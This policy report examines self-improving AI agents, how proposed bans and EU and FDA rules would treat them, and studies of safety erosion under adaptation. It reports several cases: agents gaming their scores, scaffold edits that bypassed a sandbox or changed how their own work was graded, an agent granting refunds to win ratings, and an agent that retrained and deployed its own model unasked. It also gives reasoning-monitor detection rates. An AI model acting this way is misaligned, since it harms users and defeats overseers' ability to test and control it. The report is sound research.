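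AIDE² has better protection against false gains than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent sees one score while it works, but the loop selects versions using a separate score from hidden data. Each version also has the same dollar budget per task, so it cannot win by spending more, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents cost more to run. On a type of programming task not used for selection, the share of cases in which the agent raised its visible score without a real benefit fell from 55% to 32%. Self-editing therefore does not necessarily make an agent more likely to game its score.

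One of AIDE²'s edits repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the script when it could have exploited it. Their point seems fair, but the edit still changed how the agent's own work was scored, as did the deletion of the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An inspector would have to understand both edits to know which was honest. This could be hard, since the evolved agents are complex and Srikanth and colleagues do not know which of the agents' components matter.

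The main run of AIDE² was also less self-contained than its name suggests, because the commercial agent proposed every rewrite and was never rewritten itself. It ran on a stronger model than the agent under test. When an evolved agent took over that role, the results did not show whether it did the job better.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not change the human-written procedure that turns failures into suggestions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. They tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and it reached 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a published agent designed by people. The starting agent had scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. The evolved editing procedure also helped in a new field,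 grading mathematics solutions. They caution that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### What improved?

The researchers kept the weights fixed in all of these experiments, so no model improved. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's code as the part that changes and its language model as a resource the code uses. It is harder to tell whether the agent became more capable or only better suited to its test tasks, so researchers test the finished scaffold with a different model or on different tasks.

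| Method | Developed on | Then tested on | Original scaffold | Edited scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Six sets of tasks, Qwen3-8B | Same sets, GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 62.0 |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Noisy bit strings | Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Noisy bit strings | Assigning facilities to sites | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
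| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
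| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

Most of the scaffolds carried over, some of them very well, so they contained more than tricks for one benchmark. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold added only 1.2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three of the 225 exercises. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but it is hardly any improvement. The scaffold had probably corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude did not share. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold, which gained 27 points on Polyglot, also did slightly worse than the original on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks in larger codebases. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the Polyglot gain carried over.

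The gains in these experiments might be smaller in a finished product, for two reasons. The starting agents were often deliberately simple, so the gains came partly from rediscovering what engineers already knew. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included material from public benchmarks. AIDE² is the best evidence against dismissing the gains on these grounds, because its evolved agent matched or beat a mature commercial product on four sets of tasks that had not influenced the run. One of them, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the tasks used for selection.

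One argument for exempting scaffold edits from a ban is that the frozen model sets a ceiling. The edits only bring out abilities the model already had, so the loop must stop once it has found them all. The results with GPT-3.5 support the claim that the model sets a ceiling, since a weak model could not improve its scaffold reliably. But Qwen3.6's ceiling on Polyglot was at least 42 points above its starting score, and nobody knew that beforehand. An operator can also raise the ceiling by putting next year's model into this year's scaffold. Much of the gain carries over, and the new model may write better edits.

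### The self-editing agent under the bans

The Beijing red line covers the self-editing agent on any natural reading. It refers to an AI system improving itself, and the agent's scaffold is part of the system even if its model stays the same. The red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would still apply if a company objected that the agent edits a copy and leaves the original intact. The company's best remaining defence is that an engineer approved the whole run in advance, though whether that is enough is a separate question. The Global Call's example also requires the improvement to be significant, which a rise from 20% to 50% surely is.

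Khanna's planned bill is less certain to apply, because it would ban "models" that recursively self-improve. A court that read "models" literally could rule that the ban did not apply because the model itself had not changed. The other half of the proposal, which covers systems that alter the controls that contain them, fits better. GPT-4's edits that bypassed the sandbox would be an example, and an inspector could find such edits by searching the code.

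AIDE² comes very close to the British draft's description of automated AI research because it designs and tests AI systems without a person approving each stage. The maker of a self-editing programming agent could argue that its objective was to sell a programming tool. The prosecution would reply that the tool works by redesigning and testing an AI system, namely itself.

The American bill from Sanders and Casar could apply even to a model that never edits anything, because a published scaffold is as easy to copy as a folder of skills. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 30 points on SWE-bench by using a scaffold that another model had evolved.

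Limits on training miss the self-editing agent almost entirely. MIRI's draft treaty counts computation that optimises a model's parameters, and the Darwin Gödel Machine spent its $22,000 without optimising any. Suppose that regulators also counted the computation needed to run the agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight H100 chips. At full rated speed, that is

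40 × 3,600 × 8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations,

less than an eighth of the amount at which states would have to report a training run. The actual figure would be lower, because chips rarely reach full speed.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", which would include rewriting an agent's scaffold. But whether that clause applies depends on what the work leads to, and an inspector who monitored only large training runs would have no reason to examine the rewriting. California's proposed cap on computing for self-improvement has a similar weakness, because even if officials counted every operation an agent used to rewrite its scaffold, the sum would be a tiny share of a large company's total computing.

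### Does code written by an AI keep the human exemption?

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* is meant to restrict "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation, but not software that people write. A scaffold written by a language model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because no person wrote it and nobody trained it.

This hardly matters for the self-editing agent. The plan's rule concerns AIs that improve AIs, and the language model making the edits is plainly a found system. The agent would therefore break the rule with its first successful edit, even if people had written every line of its original scaffold. The exemption would cover a hand-written program that tried different settings for an agent and kept the best, because no found system would be making the improvements.

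The finished scaffold might also count as a found system in its own right. AIDE² returns the agent with the highest grade among all those it has tried, which in mathematical notation is

a* = arg max g(a)

where g(a) is the grade of agent a. Training a neural network is also a search for the best score, although it adjusts numbers and AIDE² rewrites code. Agrawal and colleagues even describe changes to prompts and changes to weights as parts of one optimisation problem. A company could answer that ControlAI had neural networks in mind and that a readable program is a different thing. This is a reasonable account of what the drafters probably meant, but the words "mathematical optimisation" are broad enough for the other reading.

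The exemption is hardest to apply when people and models write the code together. Suppose an engineer asks a model for ten improvements to an agent, picks one, changes a few lines and installs it. If the engineer's part is enough for the code to count as human-written, a company could keep the exemption by employing somebody to choose among a model's suggestions. If it is not, a company could lose the exemption for any scaffold in which a model fixed a single bug.

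An inspector cannot reliably tell from code alone whether a person or an agent wrote it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive shows that a developer can record each edit and the agent that made it. A rule that depended on authorship would have to require such records, because a company relying on the exemption would have little reason to keep them voluntarily.

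## Does everyday adaptation weaken a system's safety training?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, protect private information and ask before taking risky steps. A system can lose these habits without gaining any new ability, and a ban on self-improvement would not cover that loss. For example, the online shop's support assistant might stop refusing dangerous requests as a side effect of learning about deliveries. Khanna's planned bill comes closest to covering this case because it applies to models that independently alter the controls on them, but that wording hardly fits a side effect.

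### Four routes to worse behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which its steps run).

The researchers tested the effect of changing the weights on models that had already trained themselves. The Absolute-Zero models write their own programming problems and learn by solving them. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises on tasks chosen to match its recent failures. For memory, they used SE-Agent, a separate programming agent that had saved strategies from three rounds of work on 50 real bug reports. For the workflow, they used AFlow, a program that spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to make it better at ordinary programming exercises. The researchers then gave the systems harmful requests,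 including a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Four Absolute-Zero models | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
| Weights | Two of these, specialised in code | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
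| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Tools | Agents using eight different models | Tasks with an insecure tool or an unsafe use of one | Not measured | 56–76% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
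| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

An agent with memory refused 159 of the 160 requests at first but only 87 after some practice at fixing bugs, even though the model's weights never changed.

The other results are harder to interpret. Two of the Absolute-Zero models began as "base" models, which have had pre-training but not the later training that usually teaches refusals, so they had little safety training to lose. The tool tests show that agents often write insecure tools and reuse them, but without a figure from before adaptation, they don't show that adaptation made the agents less safe.

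The fall in the workflow test may be mostly arithmetic. AFlow's final workflow wrote three separate answers and combined them, tending to prefer the most detailed. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Three answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a harmless-looking change can remove most refusals even though the model is no more willing to cause harm than before.

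Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would learn to please people at the expense of their real interests. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. Models that had the history in memory chose an action that harmed the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without it. In one case, a medical agent advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the results show that a misleading memory can lead to harmful choices, but not how often such a memory would form.

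In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved steadily until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. The self-trained models had declined gradually, so an operator had some chance of noticing the trend. A single event changed this agent, and an operator who tested it once a month could have missed the change for weeks.

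### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more carefully controlled test of memory in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Agents built on seven models completed only harmless tasks, on copies of websites or in a simulated household, and saved notes on how they did them. When the researchers then gave them harmful tasks, agents built on every model carried out more of those tasks than they had without notes. In the version of the experiment with a fixed set of notes, the increase ranged from 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

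Long prompts can make models less reliable, whatever the text contains. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
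| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes was therefore responsible. Agents that retrieved more notes at a time behaved worse, and none recovered its original level of safety, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the notes described how to carry out tasks, such as opening a container and placing something inside, and this seems to have pushed the agent to act when it should have refused. In other cases, the notes had only corrected the format of the agent's output, so that it completed a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. Depending on the model, these formatting cases made up 18–39% of the household cases and at most 17% of the web-browsing cases. In them the agent had become more capable, so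 a rise in harmful behaviour after adaptation does not always mean that it has become less restrained.

In both studies, most tests used requests that were harmful from the start. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a personal assistant whose user asked only for ordinary things. The assistant first did a series of tasks during which it could edit its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then gave it other tasks where applying what it had learned might be inappropriate. One assistant, for example, wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

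The researchers' software searched for tasks that only an assistant that had adapted would fail. Over all 3,435 tasks it tried along the way, the adapted assistants failed a safety check on 32.2% and matching assistants that had not adapted failed on 24.3%. This gap could be smaller in ordinary use, because the software was looking for failures. For the same reason, the final set of 720 tests greatly exaggerates the difference, with the adapted assistants failing 43.9% of the time and the others never failing.

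*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, makes a similar objection to the wider literature. It argues that harm caused by attackers, or carried over from harmful tasks, cannot show how often harmless adaptation goes wrong. To measure that, researchers would need to give agents a stream of ordinary tasks, repeat a fixed set of safety tests and record which updates the system accepted and rejected. Zhao and colleagues did the first two, and their results are strong evidence that harmless notes can weaken refusals. But their tests measure how an agent responds to harmful requests, which most users of a shop's assistant or a coding agent rarely make.

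### Errors that last

An agent may keep using a bad lesson saved in memory long after the original task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and let them save skills as they worked. They then cleared everything except the skill library and set three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session by following them. Because an attacker had supplied half of the lessons, the experiment measures how long a bad lesson lasts, not how often an agent would learn one on its own. The failures in *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, also came from deliberate attacks, some of which used the agents' memories.

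In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a trading rule, then changed the market so that the rule no longer worked. After two rounds of contrary evidence, none of the methods they tested had reliably revised the rule. The experiment measured trading skill, but agents may have similar trouble unlearning unsafe strategies.

### Training on harmless data

According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that retraining can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the models refused harmful requests less often afterwards. The 2026 study found that fine-tuning on harmless audio recordings can have a similar effect on models that process sound. In a better-known experiment, training on insecure code led to bad behaviour on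 unrelated subjects in up to 50% of cases, but that experiment differs from these because the code itself was faulty.

Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers weakened a model's safety by training it on the ordinary examples that most resembled harmful ones in its internal representation. A person may not be able to see this resemblance, so the shop's engineers could read every chat in the nightly batch and still not know which ones to leave out.

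*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why harmless data can weaken safety training, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answer and that it depends on a small share of the weights. In either case, a modest change could undo it. Developers also usually add safety training late. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, whereas behaviour learned in pre-training is much more durable. Catastrophic forgetting would then affect a model's refusals sooner than abilities it learned in pre-training, such as grammar.

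Teaching a model new claims can also change how it behaves. *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) trained models on false but harmless statements. The less a model had believed a statement beforehand, the worse it behaved afterwards, and the more its internal activity showed signs of overconfidence, dishonesty and manipulation. The pattern also held when the researchers changed one fact at a time, as an operator might do to correct an error. They found it very hard to predict from the data which training sets would make a model behave worse, even with access to its internal workings.

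Operators do not normally train their models on falsehoods, but they do train them on news, such as the name of a new prime minister, which can also contradict what a model learned in pre-training. The study did not test whether news has the same effect, and a model may well treat a dated news report differently from a bare contradiction. Still, the possibility weakens the assumption that updating a model's knowledge is the safest kind of retraining. The study suggests checking whether the model believes a new fact to prevent unwanted behaviour after an update.

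### Agents that retrained their own model

In all the experiments so far, people set up the system to learn. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on 16 September 2026, describes adaptation that nobody had requested. In a controlled experiment, Irregular, an AI security research company, gave a coding agent a routine maintenance task. The agent retrained the model behind the application it was maintaining and deployed the new version. That model also powered the agent, so future copies of the agent would run on the altered version.

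More capable models proposed such retraining even when nothing in the task suggested it, though they sometimes failed to complete it. Agents were more likely to propose it if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if a simpler repair was plainly available. In further experiments, one retrained model reproduced sensitive information it had absorbed, and another stopped refusing something it had learned to refuse. Every service and agent that shared the model inherited these changes.

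The agent was trying to fix incorrect answers, and the lost refusal was an unintended side effect. A test that covered only those answers could have shown an improvement and missed the loss. Irregular recommends that organisations decide in advance whether an agent may change the model at all, and that they evaluate and approve any changed model before using it.

### The case for letting systems adapt

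Adaptation can also improve a system's conduct, as when the CLaaS service trained a model to resist manipulation. A single system can improve in one area and get worse in another. In Shao and colleagues' tests, SEAgent became much worse at avoiding phishing websites, but its unsafe actions fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which later harmless training partly repaired a damaged model. The model's misalignment score fell from 95 to 55, though this compares only one pair of responses.

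A frozen system's knowledge goes out of date, and its existing faults remain. In Das and colleagues' final tests, assistants that could not adapt completed 35.7% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for those that could. The frozen assistants were not reliably safe either, as they failed nearly a quarter of the safety checks in the wider search.

### How well the safeguards work

The table compares systems after adaptation, with and without each safeguard. The last column gives the level before adaptation, where the researchers reported it.

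| Safeguard | Study | Measure | Without | With | Before adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief safety training after self-training | Shao and colleagues | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | Shao and colleagues | Harmful requests that succeeded | 20.6% | 13.1% | 0.6% |
| Telling the workflow's final step to consider safety | Shao and colleagues | Harmful requests that succeeded | 83.1% | 77.5% | 54.4% |
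| Checking skills when the agent saves and retrieves them | Mao and colleagues | Harm in a new session | 21.3% | 4.0% | – |
| Testing updates before accepting them | Lin and colleagues | Accepted updates that made trading worse | 12.4% | 6.2% | – |

Checking the agent's skills worked best. Mao and colleagues had a model look for unsafe steps in each new skill and delete only those steps. Another check ranked risky skills lower when the agent searched its library. The agent remained almost as good at harmless tasks during the learning phase, but it did worse at them in the new session because some deleted steps had been useful. The researchers then built a second version that kept more of the useful steps and was nearly as safe.

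An operator can also monitor an agent's reasoning. With one model, Kimi K2.5, Das and colleagues' monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the problem was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when the problem was in a tool or skill. The agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code it runs. Some companies hide their models' full reasoning, so customers have little to monitor.

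Regression tests check whether an update has damaged something that used to work. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, these tests halved the number of harmful updates but also rejected many good ones, and the share of cases in which the system missed an available improvement rose from zero to 16.5%. The tests were no better at predicting how an update would perform on new tasks, and made the system more stable mainly by letting fewer changes through. A safety test might work better than a test of trading skill, because checking whether a model still refuses a fixed list of requests is easier than checking whether a strategy will make money.

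Replay, which mixes old training examples with new ones, is a common remedy for forgetting, but there is little evidence that it works as a safety measure. The brief safety training in the table works on a similar principle, and it recovered about 70% of a small loss. Too much replay can make a model unstable, as happened in the CLaaS trial.

Another simple precaution is to save refusals in the memory store along with successes. Zhao and colleagues found that this largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests more often.

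Rollback restores the earlier version exactly. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, models without the misleading memories made none of the harmful choices. But rollback does not recover refunds the agent has already paid or private information it has disclosed.

### Forbid adaptation, or test it?

The evidence does not support a general ban on adaptation as a safety measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22% of the harmful web-browsing tasks with its notes, while GPT-4o carried out 37% without notes. A rule that allowed only frozen systems would forbid Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its notes but permit GPT-4o, the more dangerous of the two. It would also prevent some repairs or delay them until the next release.

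Leaving adaptation alone is no better supported by the evidence. In several independent studies, systems behaved more harmfully after harmless learning, whether it changed their weights, notes or tools. It is hard to predict from the data which updates will have this effect. Operators who check only whether a system has become more useful may even choose the less safe version. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, learning made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more likely to complete malicious tasks in 17.

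This is a reason to test how adapted systems behave as well as what they can do, and to compare the results with those of the version first assessed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) already compares models with and without accumulated memories in this way. An operator can run these tests before releasing a weight update or a shared skill. Notes accumulate too quickly for that, so the operator would have to test the agent often and keep earlier copies of its memory.

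A supporter of a ban could reply that tests find only the failures someone thought to look for. Testing with requests for malicious code would not have exposed the agent that learned to give away refunds. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can do between tests, for example by capping the refunds it may grant. It is a stronger reason to prevent an agent from replacing its own model, as Irregular's agent did, because the change can reach every user of that model before anyone has tested it.

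## How do existing laws treat software that keeps changing?

Medical regulators already compare updated software with the version they first assessed. American and European lawmakers have decided which changes a company may make on its own and which need a new review, and neither group has banned improvement. Manufacturers already update devices under the American rules, but the closest European rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

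### Locked and adaptive devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medical device. Its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, separates locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different result next month. The algorithm first learns from new data, and then an update puts the new version into use.

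These definitions concern behaviour, so they do not depend on where a change is stored. The coding agent has frozen weights but would probably count as adaptive, because the same request can produce a different answer after it saves a note. An ordinary chatbot fits neither definition well, because it usually generates text partly at random and can give two answers to the same question without having learned anything.

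Under the older American rules, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change generally needs a new application, which would be impractical for a product that retrains every month. The FDA's 2019 paper therefore proposed that the agency review some changes before they happen, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022.

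### What a change plan contains

A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, it works as a standing approval, one authorisation given in advance for a whole class of later changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

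1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It also specifies whether people or software will make the change, and whether all devices will receive the same version or each hospital its own.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the scores that a new version must reach.
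3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device contain a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows the plan, but probably needs one for a significant change outside it. A company that departs from its plan risks seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

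A plan cannot change what the device is for. The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, with a plan that allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model does no better on false alarms but can now predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, the FDA would require a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The FDA thus accepts better performance at the approved task but requires another review for a new ability, which is close to the distinction that a self-improvement ban needs. However, the manufacturer has to notice the new ability first, and might miss it if it ran only the planned tests.

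In the same example, the manufacturer compares each new version with the original device. If each version could instead be two points worse than the one before, ten updates could lower performance by 20 points without any of them failing a test. Requiring every version to stay within two points of the original prevents these losses from adding up.

### One device's update

Fibresolve, from IMVARIA, checks chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, version 2 uses version 1 instead.

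The team, which includes IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Neither version had been trained on these patients' data. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
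|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was not worse by 10 points or more on either measure. Both intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. Version 2 correctly identified three more patients and correctly cleared three more, which could be chance. The permitted loss was generous, because a 10-point drop in sensitivity would have meant missing about a quarter of the patients version 1 caught. A separate requirement that sensitivity exceed 30% gave some further protection.

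This update has little in common with continual learning. Engineers trained the new model on data from the same patients as version 1, so it learned nothing from patients scanned after the launch. They made one planned change, tested it and released it.

The same test would be less reassuring if the software were updated every night. The team accepted a 5% chance of passing a version that was exactly 10 points worse. If a company produced such a version every night and tested each on new patients, about 18 would pass in a year. If it tested on the same patients every time, its developers would gradually learn which changes suit those patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

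### How many plans exist

Few manufacturers use change plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with change control plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. It counted 170 devices with such plans across all types, including those without AI. The public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or specify what drop in performance would trigger retraining, so a hospital could not tell from them when its device was likely to change.

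In principle, a plan can let software install its own updates. The FDA's guidance covers automatic changes, which it also calls "continuous learning", and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these changes can go. But Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that all the AI devices then on the market were locked. Since then, there has been no clear public example of an authorised device that learns in use without a release step, although the summaries give too little detail to rule one out.

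### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in safety-regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

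The obligations for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope reports that stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028.

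Under the Act, a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company takes on a provider's duties.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American change plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes as broadly as an assessor will accept.

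CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses some difficult cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In one, a retailer retrains a tool that ranks job applicants, using the latest 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool may become less accurate for some groups. Whether this counts as a substantial modification may depend on whether the first assessment allowed for it. CERRE wants official guidance to list the kinds of change that can raise a system's risk, including new scaffolds and revised prompts as well as retraining. As of June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines.

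Another of CERRE's cases involves a hospital with AI systems from four suppliers. One system estimates how risky an operation will be, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those in its own tests and may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. Each supplier can comply with the rules while the combination becomes more dangerous.

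Article 15 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Suppose the retailer's tool ranks graduates of one college too low. Few of them are hired, so next year's training data contain few successful employees from that college, and the tool ranks its graduates lower still. The provider would have to prevent or correct this. The duty concerns bias, so it would not prohibit a feedback loop that only made a system more capable.

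The four invented systems from the start of this report are probably not high-risk. The fault detector might be if it were a safety component, but checking bottles for scratches does not make it one. The Act would therefore regulate a recruitment tool retrained once a year more strictly than an agent that rewrites its own code every hour.

### One third of the original computation

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model may become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). One indication of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the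 computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below this level. A company that exceeds it has to meet a provider's obligations only for its modification.

Take the large company that retrains a 70-billion-weight assistant every night, using 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations each time. Suppose that another developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the original training took

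6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

One third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Even if officials added all the nights together, the company would reach the threshold only after

(2.1 × 10²⁴) ÷ (4.2 × 10²⁰) = 5,000 nights,

or nearly 14 years, compared with 239 days for the limit on further training in MIRI's draft treaty. The European threshold also rises with the size of the original training run, so it allows the most retraining for the models that took the most computation to build.

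The threshold does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, a model remains the same model however much its original developer trains it further. The developer keeps its existing duties, but further training does not trigger new ones under this rule. A self-improvement ban could not include that exemption, because the loops it aims to stop are most likely to run inside the companies that build the models.

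The underlying test, a significant change in capabilities, would be more useful for a ban than the number. The edit in the MIT experiment changed a tiny share of a model's weights but greatly improved its mathematics. A regulator who looked at capabilities would notice an edit like that, but one who looked only at computation would probably ignore it.

### What a ban could borrow

Drafters of a ban could copy several parts of these schemes: changes described in advance, a fixed baseline, and a new review for anything unplanned. They would need different tests, though. Fibresolve's test set only a minimum for performance, so version 2 could have been far better than version 1 without breaking any rule. A ban on self-improvement needs a maximum, and setting one requires a way to measure capability gain, meaning an increase in what a system can do as opposed to what it knows about one user or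 site.

The schemes also depend on a stated purpose, a known test and a named manufacturer, and a general-purpose agent may have none of these. A supporter of a ban could reply that the law should require all three before letting any system change itself.

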